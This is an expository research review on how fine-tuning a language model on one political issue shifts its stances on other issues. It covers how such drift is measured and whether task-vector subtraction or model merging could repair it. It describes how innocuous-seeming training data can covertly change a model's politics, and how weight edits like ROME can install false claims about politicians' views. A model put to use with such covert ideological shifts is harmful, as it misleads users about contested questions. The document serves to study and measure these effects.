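# Subtracting ideological drift with task vectors and model merging

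## How training on one political issue shifts a model's views on others

Developers fine-tune a language model for a particular job by training it further on a small set of examples. If the examples take a side on one political issue, the model's answers on that issue usually take the same side afterwards. Its answers on other political issues often shift too. For example, a model fine-tuned only on right-leaning answers about tax policy may start to answer differently about policing or the environment. Task vectors and model merging edit a model's internal numbers after training, and in principle they could remove the unintended shifts while keeping the intended stance.

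The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, though it may already have had other training, such as training to follow instructions. The target stance is the position on one issue that the developer wants to train into the model. Off-target drift is any unintended change in the model's positions on issues absent from the fine-tuning data. A model's "position" or "view" here means only a regularity in its answers.

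### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them, mostly in matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) that multiply the signals passing through the model. Training changes the weights in small steps to make the example texts more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the base weights Φ₀ become Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ lists the change to each weight.

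Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a base matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. For an input x, the layer then computes

W₀x + BAx.

B starts at zero, so at the first step of training the model behaves exactly like the base model. A 12,288-by-12,288 matrix, the size Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-2 update to it has only about 49,000 trainable ones. The trained pair of matrices is called a LoRA adapter.

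Because the update BA is added to the base weights W₀, anyone who has the update can subtract it to recover the base weights. Hu and colleagues describe this as a way to switch a model between tasks. In a model with political drift, subtracting the whole update would remove all of the drift, but it would also remove the target stance. A useful repair has to subtract only part of the update, which can work only if the part that causes the drift is separable from the part that carries the target stance.

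### Measuring the drift

Researchers measure drift with a stance score, which places a model's answers about an issue on a left-to-right scale. They usually ask the model a list of questions, have a second language model (the judge) rate each answer, and average the ratings. The drift on an issue is the fine-tuned model's average minus the base model's.

Such a score describes a model under a particular set of prompts. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, varying the political slant of the wording and what users revealed about themselves. The models' answers shifted with the framing, and when users stated an ideology, the answers moved towards it. A before-and-after comparison is therefore meaningful only if the prompts stay the same, and its result applies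 only to prompts of that kind.

The finding that training a model on one political topic shifts its stance on others dates to Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They used GPT-4 to build IdeoINST, about 6,000 questions on six topics in American politics (crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science), each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers from one side of one topic, after filtering out questions that touched the other five, and scored the results from −1 (left) to +1 (right). GPT-3.5 went from −0.82 to +0.63 on race after right-leaning training on crime and guns alone. For Llama-2-7B, a hundred examples were enough to shift its stance clearly on some topics. The test probably contributed to swings of that size, because the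 models were prompted for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". There were also exceptions, such as Llama-2-7B moving further left on guns (−0.06 to −0.25) after right-leaning training on immigration. The general pattern has held up, though, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, attribute it to "general political neurons" that influence many topics.

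### Dry economics, broad drift

The IdeoINST answers are openly partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) asked whether much drier material would have the same effect. They wrote 200 technical economics questions and had a Claude model answer each from a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced school of thought, telling it to avoid parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moralising. For instance, on the best tax base for raising revenue, the right-leaning answer favours consumption taxes and low rates, while the left-leaning one favours progressive taxes that reach capital income, and both read like a textbook. All the sets of answers passed OpenAI's moderation screening, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one set at a time.

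They then asked the tuned models about ten kinds of subject that the economics data never mentions, among them criminal justice, medicine, education, pre-1900 history and cultural taste. A GPT-4.1 judge scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a positive shift here is a leftward one, the reverse of the convention in Chen and colleagues' work. For a category k,

Δₖ = (mean score of the fine-tuned model) − (mean score of the base model),

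with the mean taken over several answers to each prompt and then over the prompts. Graham and colleagues use "generalisation breadth" for the range of untrained categories in which this shift differs reliably from zero.

Training on left-leaning economics data moved GPT-4.1's average score outside economics by +0.168, and training on right-leaning data moved it by −0.186. The base model scores about 0.58 on these subjects, slightly left of the midpoint, so the two tuned models score about 0.75 and 0.39. Both models drifted in all ten categories. After right-leaning training, the drift was largest on criminal justice (−0.32) and smallest on cultural taste (−0.13). Answers on everyday matters such as consumer preferences also shifted (−0.18 after right-leaning training and +0.16 after left-leaning training), while answers to control questions on topics such as jigsaw puzzles hardly changed.

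Practical training data shifted the models' views on other topics nearly as much. The table gives the mean shifts outside the training topic that Graham and colleagues report for GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3 12B, a smaller Google model with downloadable weights.

| Training data | Examples | Shift in GPT-4.1 | Shift in Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 | +0.087 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 | −0.039 |
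| Business and finance advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 | not reported |
| Business and finance advice, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 | not reported |
| Human-resources advice | 50 | +0.152 | +0.046 |

The most striking result comes from the human-resources set, which produced about 90% as large a shift as the left-leaning economics set with a quarter as many examples. Its answers recommend pay-equity audits and treat an employee's pronouns as a matter of basic respect, so most American readers could guess the author's politics. But a company could easily commission guidance like this for its staff without intending to change what the model writes about the environment.

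The evidence that drift exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Graham and colleagues rescored the economics results with three other judge models, and the shifts correlated at 0.98 or better with the original ones. However, the mean shift across ten categories varied by judge, from +0.15 to +0.24 after left-leaning training and from −0.14 to −0.21 after right-leaning training. The researchers also ran a test without a judge, in which the model chose between a left-coded and a right-coded option. The base GPT-4.1 chose the left-coded option 70% of the time, the right-tuned model 42% and the left-tuned model 86%. On the Political Compass, a public questionnaire that scores economic views from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the right-tuned model moved from −8.4 to −4.0. Drift is movement relative to the base model, so a model can drift far to the right and still be left of center,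 as this one did.

These political shifts do not appear to reflect general damage to the model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math word problems, every politically tuned GPT-4.1 scored within one percentage point of the base model's 94.6%. The only large drop, 16 points, was in a model trained on false claims about food safety. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only for lost ability would therefore miss the political shifts.

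The Gemma-3 replication is important for weight repair despite its small shifts, because the researchers trained it with LoRA adapters on open weights. Its shifts went in the same directions as GPT-4.1's, but the leftward shift was about half as large and the rightward one about a fifth as large. Answers meant to be politically balanced moved Gemma further right (−0.060) than right-leaning answers did. The drift also grew with adapter capacity and training length. With eight passes through the data, raising the adapter rank from 32 to 64 increased the rightward economics shift from −0.020 to −0.039 and the leftward one from +0.060 to +0.087. On the forced-choice test, however, the rightward shift (18 points) was well over twice the leftward one (7 points). Testing a repair on Gemma with only one of these two measures could therefore give the wrong idea of which model needed more repair.

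### What prompting does and does not reproduce

Fine-tuning may cause this drift only by bringing out associations GPT-4.1 already has, such as one between free-market economics and conservative views on crime. Graham and colleagues tested this with few-shot prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They put five question-and-answer pairs from the training set into the prompt and told the base model to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics, "not just economics". They call the difference between the fine-tuned model's shift and the prompted model's shift "generalisation amplification".

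On new economics questions, the gap between prompting and fine-tuning was small. With right-leaning examples, prompting moved the base model by −0.21 and fine-tuning moved it by −0.26. With left-leaning examples, the shifts were +0.17 and +0.24. Outside economics, prompting reproduced most of the fine-tuning shift only with left-leaning examples, where its mean shift across the ten categories was about +0.15, roughly three-quarters of the fine-tuned model's. With right-leaning examples, the mean shift was about −0.01 for prompting and about −0.20 for fine-tuning, and the prompted model moved left on criminal justice.

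The sceptic is mostly right about the left-leaning model and mostly wrong about the right-leaning one. The base model's lean may explain the difference, since left-coded examples push it the way it already tends to go. The comparison is also not quite even, because the prompt contained five examples while fine-tuning used two hundred, all of which would have fitted in a prompt. Still, the right-leaning result is encouraging for efforts to repair a drifted model. With five suitable examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 gives right-leaning answers on economics and keeps its other positions roughly where they were. The model can therefore take the target stance without the drift, at least when prompted. Whether some set of weights close to the fine-tuned ones would do the same is an open question that the prompting experiment cannot settle.

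### Two results that do not fit a single left–right axis

A single left-right line oversimplifies off-target drift, even in Graham and colleagues' data, so a repair may need to remove more than one thing. They asked the models leading questions to draw out extreme views and scored how extreme the answers were from 0 to 1. The right-tuned economics model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right questions, as expected, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones.

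The clearest counterexample is *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026). Terry fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B twice with LoRA, each time on just under a hundred examples asking for the model's favourite sports team. The answers were teams from coastal American states in one set and teams from the South in the other. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern model more conservative, and wrote down nine test questions in advance, each asking for a rating from 0 to 9 on a subject such as abortion, immigration or the Republican Party.

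The models did not shift in the hypothesised directions. Both moved well away from the base model, but they resembled each other on most questions and neither had a clear partisan tilt. Both supported the Second Amendment, a conservative position, more than the base model did, and both also leaned towards supporting abortion. The main change was that the tuned models spread their probability over several digits, whereas the base model had put at least 95% on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. When Terry asked the tuned models to explain their most unusual ratings, some explanations were coherent, some were nonsense and some contradicted the rating, as when a model that had rated its support for gay marriage at 1 wrote that its "response should have been a 9".

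Terry suggests that the models may have learned to voice opinions, where the base model tends to say it has none, or may have lost some coherence and be producing noise. The study has no third model trained on equally short answers without a regional pattern, so its results don't show which explanation is right. In other conditions, cultural cues can shift a model's politics in a consistent direction. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a hundred short answers about musical taste, with country music on one side and hip-hop on the other, and found mean shifts of about −0.22 and +0.15 across their ten categories. Those answers gave reasons and attitudes, while Terry's gave only the name of a team, which may be too little for a model to infer anything about the speaker. If the drift in Terry's models is mostly lost coherence, a repair aimed at ideology would leave most of it in place.

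Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (September 2026) got a more mixed result from a different kind of training. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, they simulated a model learning from the approval of a partisan audience. They took survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ and had each base model generate eight candidate answers per question. Simulated users then marked the answers that their party favours. One copy of each model learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. The researchers trained the copies through LoRA adapters, using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the rejected one.

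On unseen questions, the two copies chose different answers 41% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12% in Mistral-7B and 21% in GPT-OSS-20B. In all five runs for each model, the differences followed party lines on average. In a harder test, the training data left out a whole area, such as foreign policy or economic policy and welfare, and the test questions covered only that area. In Qwen, the copies still differed on 34% to 40% of questions, depending on the prompt format. The partisan gap between them was about two-thirds of its full size under one format and more than four-fifths under the other. In Mistral, partisan transfer was stable mainly on economic policy and welfare. In GPT-OSS, the copies differed, but the political direction of the difference changed with the subject and the format.

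The study's design limits how much can be concluded from these results. Törnberg and colleagues did not train pairs of models on the same audience, so some of the raw disagreement may be ordinary variation between training runs. The consistent partisan ordering is stronger evidence. Some held-out areas had very few questions, with only eight on foreign policy. Each model was also trained on every area but one, which is much broader than training on a single issue, and the main comparison is between the two copies, so it does not measure how far each one moved from the base. Even so, only one of the three models given the same training showed broad, orderly transfer. The researchers suggest that political adaptation may depend on model-specific associations between issues. If so, a repair that works on one family of models may have to be refitted from scratch for another.

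### The need for the weights

None of these researchers tried to undo the drift by editing the weights afterwards. They could not have done so for GPT-4.1, which is the most thoroughly measured case and provides the strongest evidence of off-target drift. Subtracting or averaging weights requires a copy of them, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers query the resulting model but not download it. Outsiders can edit the weights of Gemma, Qwen or Mistral, but the drift in those models is smaller or less regular, and with a rightward shift of only 0.039, it would be hard to tell a good repair from a mediocre one.

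Access to fine-tuning for closed models is narrowing as well. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI notified developers of changes to the availability of self-serve fine-tuning. According to the notice, quoted in the developer forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Until then, customers can change the prompts or filter the answers, but only OpenAI can edit the weights.

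## What counts as drift and what counts as a repair

Deciding whether a weight edit is a repair requires measuring both how much of the target stance survived and how much off-target drift remains. If drift were the only measure, restoring the base weights would count as a perfect repair, even though it would also remove the target stance.

### Target retention and residual drift

Target retention is the share of the trained change on the target issue that survives the repair. With stance scores for the base, fine-tuned and repaired models, it is

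(repaired − base) / (fine-tuned − base).

A value of 100% means the stance is where fine-tuning put it, and 0% means it is back at the base model's position.

Residual drift covers the other issues. Zhang and colleagues take the root mean square of a model's shifts from the base on these issues, which is the square root of the average squared shift. Residual drift is this figure after the repair divided by the figure before it, so 0% is a complete repair.

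Suppose a developer moves a model's score on taxation from −0.6 to +0.8, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and a repair brings it back to +0.5. The model keeps 1.1 of the 1.4-point shift, so target retention is 79%. Suppose also that the tax training moved the model rightward by 0.5 on policing, 0.4 on immigration and 0.3 on the environment, and that after the repair these shifts are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. Their root mean square falls from 0.41 to 0.14, which gives a residual drift of 35%. The plain average of the repaired shifts is zero even though drift remains, because the overshoot on immigration cancels the other two shifts.

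The apparent size of a repair also depends on whether it is reported as a ratio or a difference. Zhang and colleagues report that freezing "general political neurons" during fine-tuning reduced cross-topic generalisation in Llama-3.1-8B by 20.6%. Averaged over their six training topics, the root-mean-square shift fell from 0.63 to 0.42. The 20.6% seems to come from this drop of 0.21 points on the stance scale. As a ratio, 67% of the drift remained, a reduction of about a third.

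Ratios become unreliable when fine-tuning has moved the model only slightly. Graham and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.056 to −0.021 for Gemma-3's average shift after right-leaning economics training, so the drift to be repaired is uncertain by more than a factor of two. Random variation between answers also raises a root mean square, since squares are never negative, so even a perfect repair would score somewhat above 0%. Scoring the base model twice and comparing the results shows how much of the figure is noise.

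### Positions that follow from the target stance

Residual drift counts every off-target change as an error, but some changes are consequences of the target stance. If a developer trains a model to hold that governments should never tax income from capital, the model should also oppose a new tax on dividends. A repair that restored the base model's support for that tax would make the model contradict itself. Researchers who edit single facts in a model's weights can test whether such consequences follow. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions whose answers should change as a result of an edit.

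Other positions are merely correlated with the target stance in public opinion. Americans who want lower taxes often want tougher sentencing too, but the case for lower taxes does not imply tougher sentencing. Musical taste is the clearest example of drift by association. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers expressing a preference for country music over hip-hop, its economic score on the Political Compass went from −8.4 to +3.4, and its social score went from −8.1 (libertarian) to +6.1 (authoritarian). On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice questionnaire, its agreement with the AfD, the rightmost party in the Bundestag, rose from 24% to 89%, although liking country music does not imply any position on German policy. The economics models even drifted on physical directions. When asked to choose between turning left and right, the base model chose right 45% of the time,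 the right-tuned model 49% and the left-tuned model 36%. This may be only a shallow association between words.

Many cases fall in between, and how to classify them depends on the reasons given in the training answers. The right-leaning economics answers stress the unintended consequences of regulation, so a rightward shift on the environment (−0.25) partly follows from that argument. The larger shift on criminal justice (−0.32) is harder to derive, since distrust of government could equally support shorter sentences.

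A reasonable rule is to call a position entailed only if rejecting it would be inconsistent with accepting the trained answers and the reasons given for them. Every other shift counts towards residual drift. Entailed positions need a separate score, because a good repair should leave them where the fine-tuning put them. Someone who has not seen the results should sort the positions, because a researcher who has seen them could make a disappointing repair look better by reclassifying the issues on which it failed. The rule applies only if the developer wanted just the narrow stance, since a developer who wanted a thoroughly conservative model would have little drift to repair.

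### Base models that already lean left

Both measures take the base model as their reference, and base models are rarely neutral. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven of them fell between 19 and 39. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tested models on real parliamentary motions from three European countries and found that the models clustered on the centre-left in each country. The lean also varies by issue. Zhang and colleagues measured the untuned Llama-3.1-8B at −0.78 on race and on the economy, but only −0.21 on science.

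A complete repair restores the original model's left lean, which by some standards makes the model less even-handed. Graham and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's answers to 1,506 Pew survey questions with those of American Democrats and Republicans. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the base model scored 0.709 for similarity to Democrats and 0.662 for similarity to Republicans. After right-leaning economics training, the scores were 0.710 and 0.703. A full repair would restore the gap between the two scores that this training had almost eliminated.

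This is a reason to distinguish repair from neutrality. A repair restores the positions the developer never asked to change. Neutrality has to be measured against a separate reference point, such as equal similarity to both parties, and a developer who wants it will also have to change the base model.

### Drift from balanced data

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base also mixes the effect of the data's slant with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Graham and colleagues can separate the two because they trained a third model on balanced answers to the same economics questions. The table shows their results, with judged shifts averaged over ten subjects outside economics and negative numbers meaning a rightward shift.

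| Measure | Base | Right-leaning data | Balanced data | Left-leaning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, judged shift | 0 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4.1, left-coded choices | 70% | 42% | 59% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1, Political Compass economic score | −8.4 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −10.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, judged shift | 0 | −0.039 | −0.060 | +0.087 |
| Gemma-3 12B, left-coded choices | 39% | 21% | 32% | 46% |

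The balanced data moved both models rightward on every measure. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics still has right-coded implications relative to a left-leaning base, which is plausible. But style also plays a part, since GPT-4.1's shift shrank from −0.05 to −0.02 when they rewrote the balanced answers in the tone of an ordinary chat assistant and kept the arguments the same.

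For GPT-4.1, balanced data alone produces about a quarter of the right-tuned model's shift. A repair that perfectly removed the effect of the slant would therefore leave a shift of about −0.05. The same repair would leave the left-tuned model slightly to the right of the base. In Gemma, right-leaning data oddly moved the judged score left by 0.021 relative to balanced data, although the forced-choice test still shows a rightward effect of 11 percentage points.

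Text with no political content can also move the scores. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral. Across both axes of the test, the neutral datasets produced statistically significant shifts in 26 of 32 comparisons, and the political ones in 24. These counts don't measure the size or direction of the shifts, so political data may still move models further or more consistently. But the counts show that a shift on the Political Compass is weak evidence that a model has picked up an ideology from its training data.

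The base model should stay the reference for residual drift, because users notice the whole change, whatever its cause. But a model trained on balanced data is the better reference for working out what a repair removed. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses a design that would suit this second comparison. It trains two LoRA adapters from the same starting point, one on a corpus about a constitution (a set of principles for the model) and one on a control corpus, and uses the difference between them. If the two corpora were slanted and balanced answers, whatever the adapters had in common, such as an academic tone, would largely cancel out.

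### Controls that a repair must beat

Damage to a model can look like a repair. GPT-4.1 scores about 0.58 on Graham and colleagues' off-target questions before fine-tuning and about 0.39 after right-leaning training. If an edit garbled the model so badly that the judge gave every answer a neutral 0.5, the average shift would shrink from 0.19 to 0.08, and the measured residual drift would be roughly 42%. In the taxation example, a garbled model that scored 0 would still have a target retention of 43%.

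Comparing a repair with a random edit of the same size shows how much of the apparent repair is damage. Size here means the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, where they subtracted skills from robot-control models. In their first test, subtracting a skill's task vector (its fine-tuned weights minus the base weights) cut success to zero for three of four skills, while a random change with the same norm reduced success on the target by only 25%. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) uses a stricter control for a weight edit that improves spatial reasoning. It randomly shuffles the edit's values within each block of weights, which preserves both the values and the norm. With the shuffled edit, accuracy returned to the base level.

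*Scalpel and Brush* (2026) also compares its edits with random ones of the same size, and checks whether an edit changed the model's solution or only how the model writes its answer. Political tests need a similar check, because a model that has started to refuse questions or answer in fragments may score closer to the middle without having moved back towards its old positions.

Scaling down the whole update is probably a harder control to beat. The developer keeps only a fraction λ of the task vector τ, so the weights become base + λτ. *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) does this for factual updates by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the base weights. If every stance score moved in proportion to λ, keeping 79% of the update would give target retention and residual drift of 79% each. The repair in the taxation example has the same target retention with only 35% residual drift,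 so it would be much better than scaling. Real scores may not move in proportion to λ, so a fair comparison measures the scaled model at several values of λ and uses the one whose target retention matches the repair's.

Another alternative that takes little compute is to use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through fine-tuning. The nearest evidence comes from Graham and colleagues, who trained Gemma for both four and eight passes through the data. The rightward shift was −0.035 after four passes and −0.039 after eight, and the leftward shift was +0.073 after four and +0.087 after eight. These were separate training runs, not checkpoints from one run, and there are no scores for them on economics itself, so the shorter training may have weakened the target stance just as much.

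Most repairs also have an adjustable strength, and a researcher who picks the best strength on the test questions will overstate the result. Wang and colleagues chose the strength on one set of starting positions for the robot and tested it on another. The five skills they had managed to suppress still had a success rate of zero, but the other skills kept only 52% of their normal success on average, and four of the five edits reduced at least one unrelated skill to zero. An average can hide such failures, so researchers running a political test should report the result on the worst issue alongside residual drift.

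### Problems with the scores themselves

If a judge model understates every shift by the same proportion, the error cancels out of both ratios. But judges score leftward and rightward shifts differently. Of the four judges that scored the slanted economics models, GPT-4o measured the smallest rightward shift and the largest leftward one, and Claude Sonnet 5 measured the reverse. If a repair pushed a right-tuned model past the base model to the left, the residual drift would look considerably worse in GPT-4o's scores than in Claude's.

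A measure of target retention also has to account for models that state a position and then argue against it. Cao and colleagues used ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one layer to change a single fact, to make Mistral-7B say that Kamala Harris supports an "absolute right to gun ownership". The edited model did, but then explained that she had co-authored a bill to ban assault weapons. Their scoring gives 0 if the answer lacks the intended opinion, 1 if it states the opinion without consistent evidence and 2 if the evidence fits. A similar score would also suit a repaired model, since a bare statement of the target stance is a poor substitute for the reasoned answers the developer trained it to give.

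Forced-choice questions can be scored without a judge, but the order of the options affects the answers. The base GPT-4.1 picked the left-coded option 61% of the time when the right-coded option came first and 78% when the left-coded option came first. For the right-tuned model, the figures were 23% and 62%. Fine-tuning therefore moved the model rightward and strengthened its preference for the first option. The measured shift was 38 points with the right-coded option always first, but 27 when averaged over both orders. If the test used only one order, an edit that removed only the order preference could look like an ideological repair. Graham and colleagues describe the two-order procedure only for GPT-4.1, so their Gemma figures may still include some of this effect.

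Questionnaires can exaggerate small changes too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed the Political Compass's unpublished scoring formula and found that only 18 propositions affect the economic score. If a test records only the model's most likely answer to each, a slight change in probabilities can flip a few answers and change the score a lot. This is a reason not to read much into the half-point gap between the balanced and right-leaning models in the table. The paper instead computes an expected score from the probabilities of all four answer options. This method is better for judging repairs because they may change the probabilities without changing the most likely answer.

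### Issues that nobody thought to test

Residual drift covers only the issues on the researcher's list. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their categories cannot reveal shifts they did not anticipate, and one of their side tests found strange shifts that a political questionnaire would have missed. They gave the models messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly the answers pushed back, from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.74 to 0.51 after training on right-leaning business and finance advice, but rose to 0.82 after training on the academic right-leaning economics answers instead.

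A repair can cause new shifts. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one social bias, such as a stereotype, can make others worse, and one of the methods it tests edits the model's weights. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), which measures the sentiment that models assign to politicians, warns that fixing bias in one task does not guarantee neutrality in others. A partial safeguard is to fit the repair on some issues and test it on others chosen by a different person, including a few unrelated to politics. This may still miss a disposition that the edit has hidden but not removed.

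### The state of direct evidence

A small search of preprints in December 2026 found no experiment that edits the weights of a politically drifted model and then measures both target retention and residual drift. The search was too narrow to establish that none exists. The closest studies it found each include some parts of such an experiment.

Zhang and colleagues come closest on measurement. They score the model on topics it was not trained on and compare their method with freezing randomly selected neurons. After training on crime, the root-mean-square shift was 0.847 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.433 with their method and 0.907 with random neurons frozen. But their method works during fine-tuning, so it does not repair a model that has already drifted. They also show the target stance only in charts.

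The nearest study on weight editing is by Cao and colleagues. They collected 2,178 recorded positions of 261 American public figures and tried to reverse them with eight methods, five of which change weights. After an edit, they ask about the same person's other positions and about other people's positions on the same issue, which tests for unintended change on political questions. However, the edits take a model that had not drifted and install false claims about what politicians think. A model could misreport Harris's view of gun ownership while its own answers about gun policy stayed the same.

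Other researchers have changed a model's politics through its activations, the signals that pass through it as it runs. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to locate a partisan direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and shifted the model's output by removing or amplifying that direction. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) derives similar directions from left- and right-leaning prompts. These results make it more plausible that many political positions share a common component, but they don't show whether a fine-tuning update contains a matching component that someone could remove from the weights.

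*Geometry of Values* (2026), which concerns ethical preferences, is the closest example of weight edits aimed at a model's values. It starts with models trained to prefer one value over another and tries to reverse the preference by reversing the task vector. Reversing the whole vector also made the models worse at following formatting instructions.

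## Task vectors and what subtracting one does

A task vector is the difference that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. If θ₀ stands for the base weights and θ_ft for the fine-tuned weights, both written as long lists of numbers, the task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ₀.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) proposed editing models by adding, subtracting and scaling task vectors. The arithmetic takes very little computation, but the models must share an architecture. For a LoRA adapter, a layer's task vector is the product BA. To subtract it, a developer flips the sign of A or B but not both, because flipping both leaves the product unchanged.

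### Two operations that share the name negation

Negation means subtracting a scaled task vector, and the result depends on which model the vector came from. Suppose a developer subtracts a multiple α of the drifted model's own task vector:

θ_ft − ατ = θ₀ + (1 − α)τ.

Subtracting α times the update from the fine-tuned model is the same as scaling the whole update by λ = 1 − α, so it can separate the target stance from the drift only if the two fade at different rates. At α = 1 the model is the base again, and at higher values it moves away from the base in the direction opposite to the update.

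The other kind uses a second vector v, taken from a model that someone has separately trained to express the unwanted ideology:

θ_ft − βv = θ₀ + τ − βv.

Since v can point in a different direction from τ, this edit can in principle be selective. In the earlier taxation example, training moved the model by 1.4 points on taxation, 0.5 on policing, 0.4 on immigration and 0.3 on the environment. Suppose v alone would move the base model by 0.3 on taxation, 0.5 on policing, 0.6 on immigration and 0.4 on the environment. If the effects add, subtracting 0.8v leaves off-target shifts of 0.10 on policing, −0.08 on immigration and −0.02 on the environment. Residual drift is then 18% and target retention is 83%.

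The outcome is much worse if v has a large effect on the target issue. If v moved taxation by 0.9 instead of 0.3, residual drift would still be 18%, but target retention would fall to 49%. A vector trained on a wide range of conservative positions would probably have a large effect on taxation, since low taxes are a typical conservative position.

Most experiments with a separately trained vector subtract it from the base model, giving θ₀ − βv. They test whether this weakens an unwanted behaviour and how much it reduces general ability. But the base model has no newly trained stance to preserve, so these experiments provide little evidence about target retention.

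### The assumption that effects add up

The taxation example assumes that changes which add up in the weights also add up in the answers. Neural networks are nonlinear, so this need not be true. It is approximately true for small changes. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output for an input x, and let the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) list how fast that output changes as each weight changes. For a small weight change δ,

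f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + δ·∇f(x; θ₀).

The last term is linear in δ, so the effects of τ and −βv add. Under this approximation, subtracting v leaves an answer about taxation unchanged only if v·∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for that question.

Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), describes a case in which adding task vectors has an exact meaning. If fine-tuning consists of one gradient descent step computed from the whole dataset, the task vector is −η∇L(θ₀), where L is the model's average error on the data and η is the step size. Adding the vectors for two datasets then gives exactly the same weights as one step of joint training on both. With more steps, the two results differ by an amount that depends on the curvature of L. The proof does not cover Adam, the family of algorithms normally used to train language models, and the thesis's explicit limit on the difference does not cover transformers,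 the architecture of all the language models discussed here. Graham and colleagues' Gemma models, which were trained on up to eight passes through their data, are therefore well outside the exact case.

Task arithmetic can work even where the linear approximation is poor. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested it on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Linear approximations of the fine-tuned models performed clearly worse than the models themselves, so fine-tuning had not stayed in the linear range. Adding and subtracting vectors still worked. The researchers concluded that the necessary condition is what they call weight disentanglement. Take several task vectors τ₁, …, τ_T, where each τ_t has its own set of inputs D_t and the sets do not overlap. The model is weight-disentangled if, for the scaling factors α_t in use,

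f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) when x is in D_t,

and the output equals f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets. In other words, each vector changes the model's output only on its own inputs.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured violations of this condition by counting how often adding a second vector changed the prediction of a model that had only the relevant one. CLIP had few violations close to its base weights and more once the scaling factors exceeded 1. Randomly initialised networks did not meet the condition, so it seems to come from pre-training. Fine-tuning a linearised version of the model strengthened the condition and made negation more precise. In a small CLIP model, subtracting a task vector then cut average accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, at almost the same accuracy on a control task. But a developer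 has to choose linearised fine-tuning before training starts, so it cannot help a model that has already drifted.

A model with off-target drift violates weight disentanglement by definition, because a vector trained on taxation has changed its answers about policing. Repairing the model by subtraction therefore also assumes that the task vector is roughly the sum of one part that acts on taxation and another that acts on the other issues, and that v matches the second part.

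There are theoretical reasons to doubt this. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that, under the linear approximation, two tasks do not interfere if the model uses separate internal features for each. They add that models rarely meet this condition in practice because tasks often share features, and that a vector that changes a shared feature will usually affect both tasks. The "general political neurons" that Zhang and colleagues describe would be such shared features.

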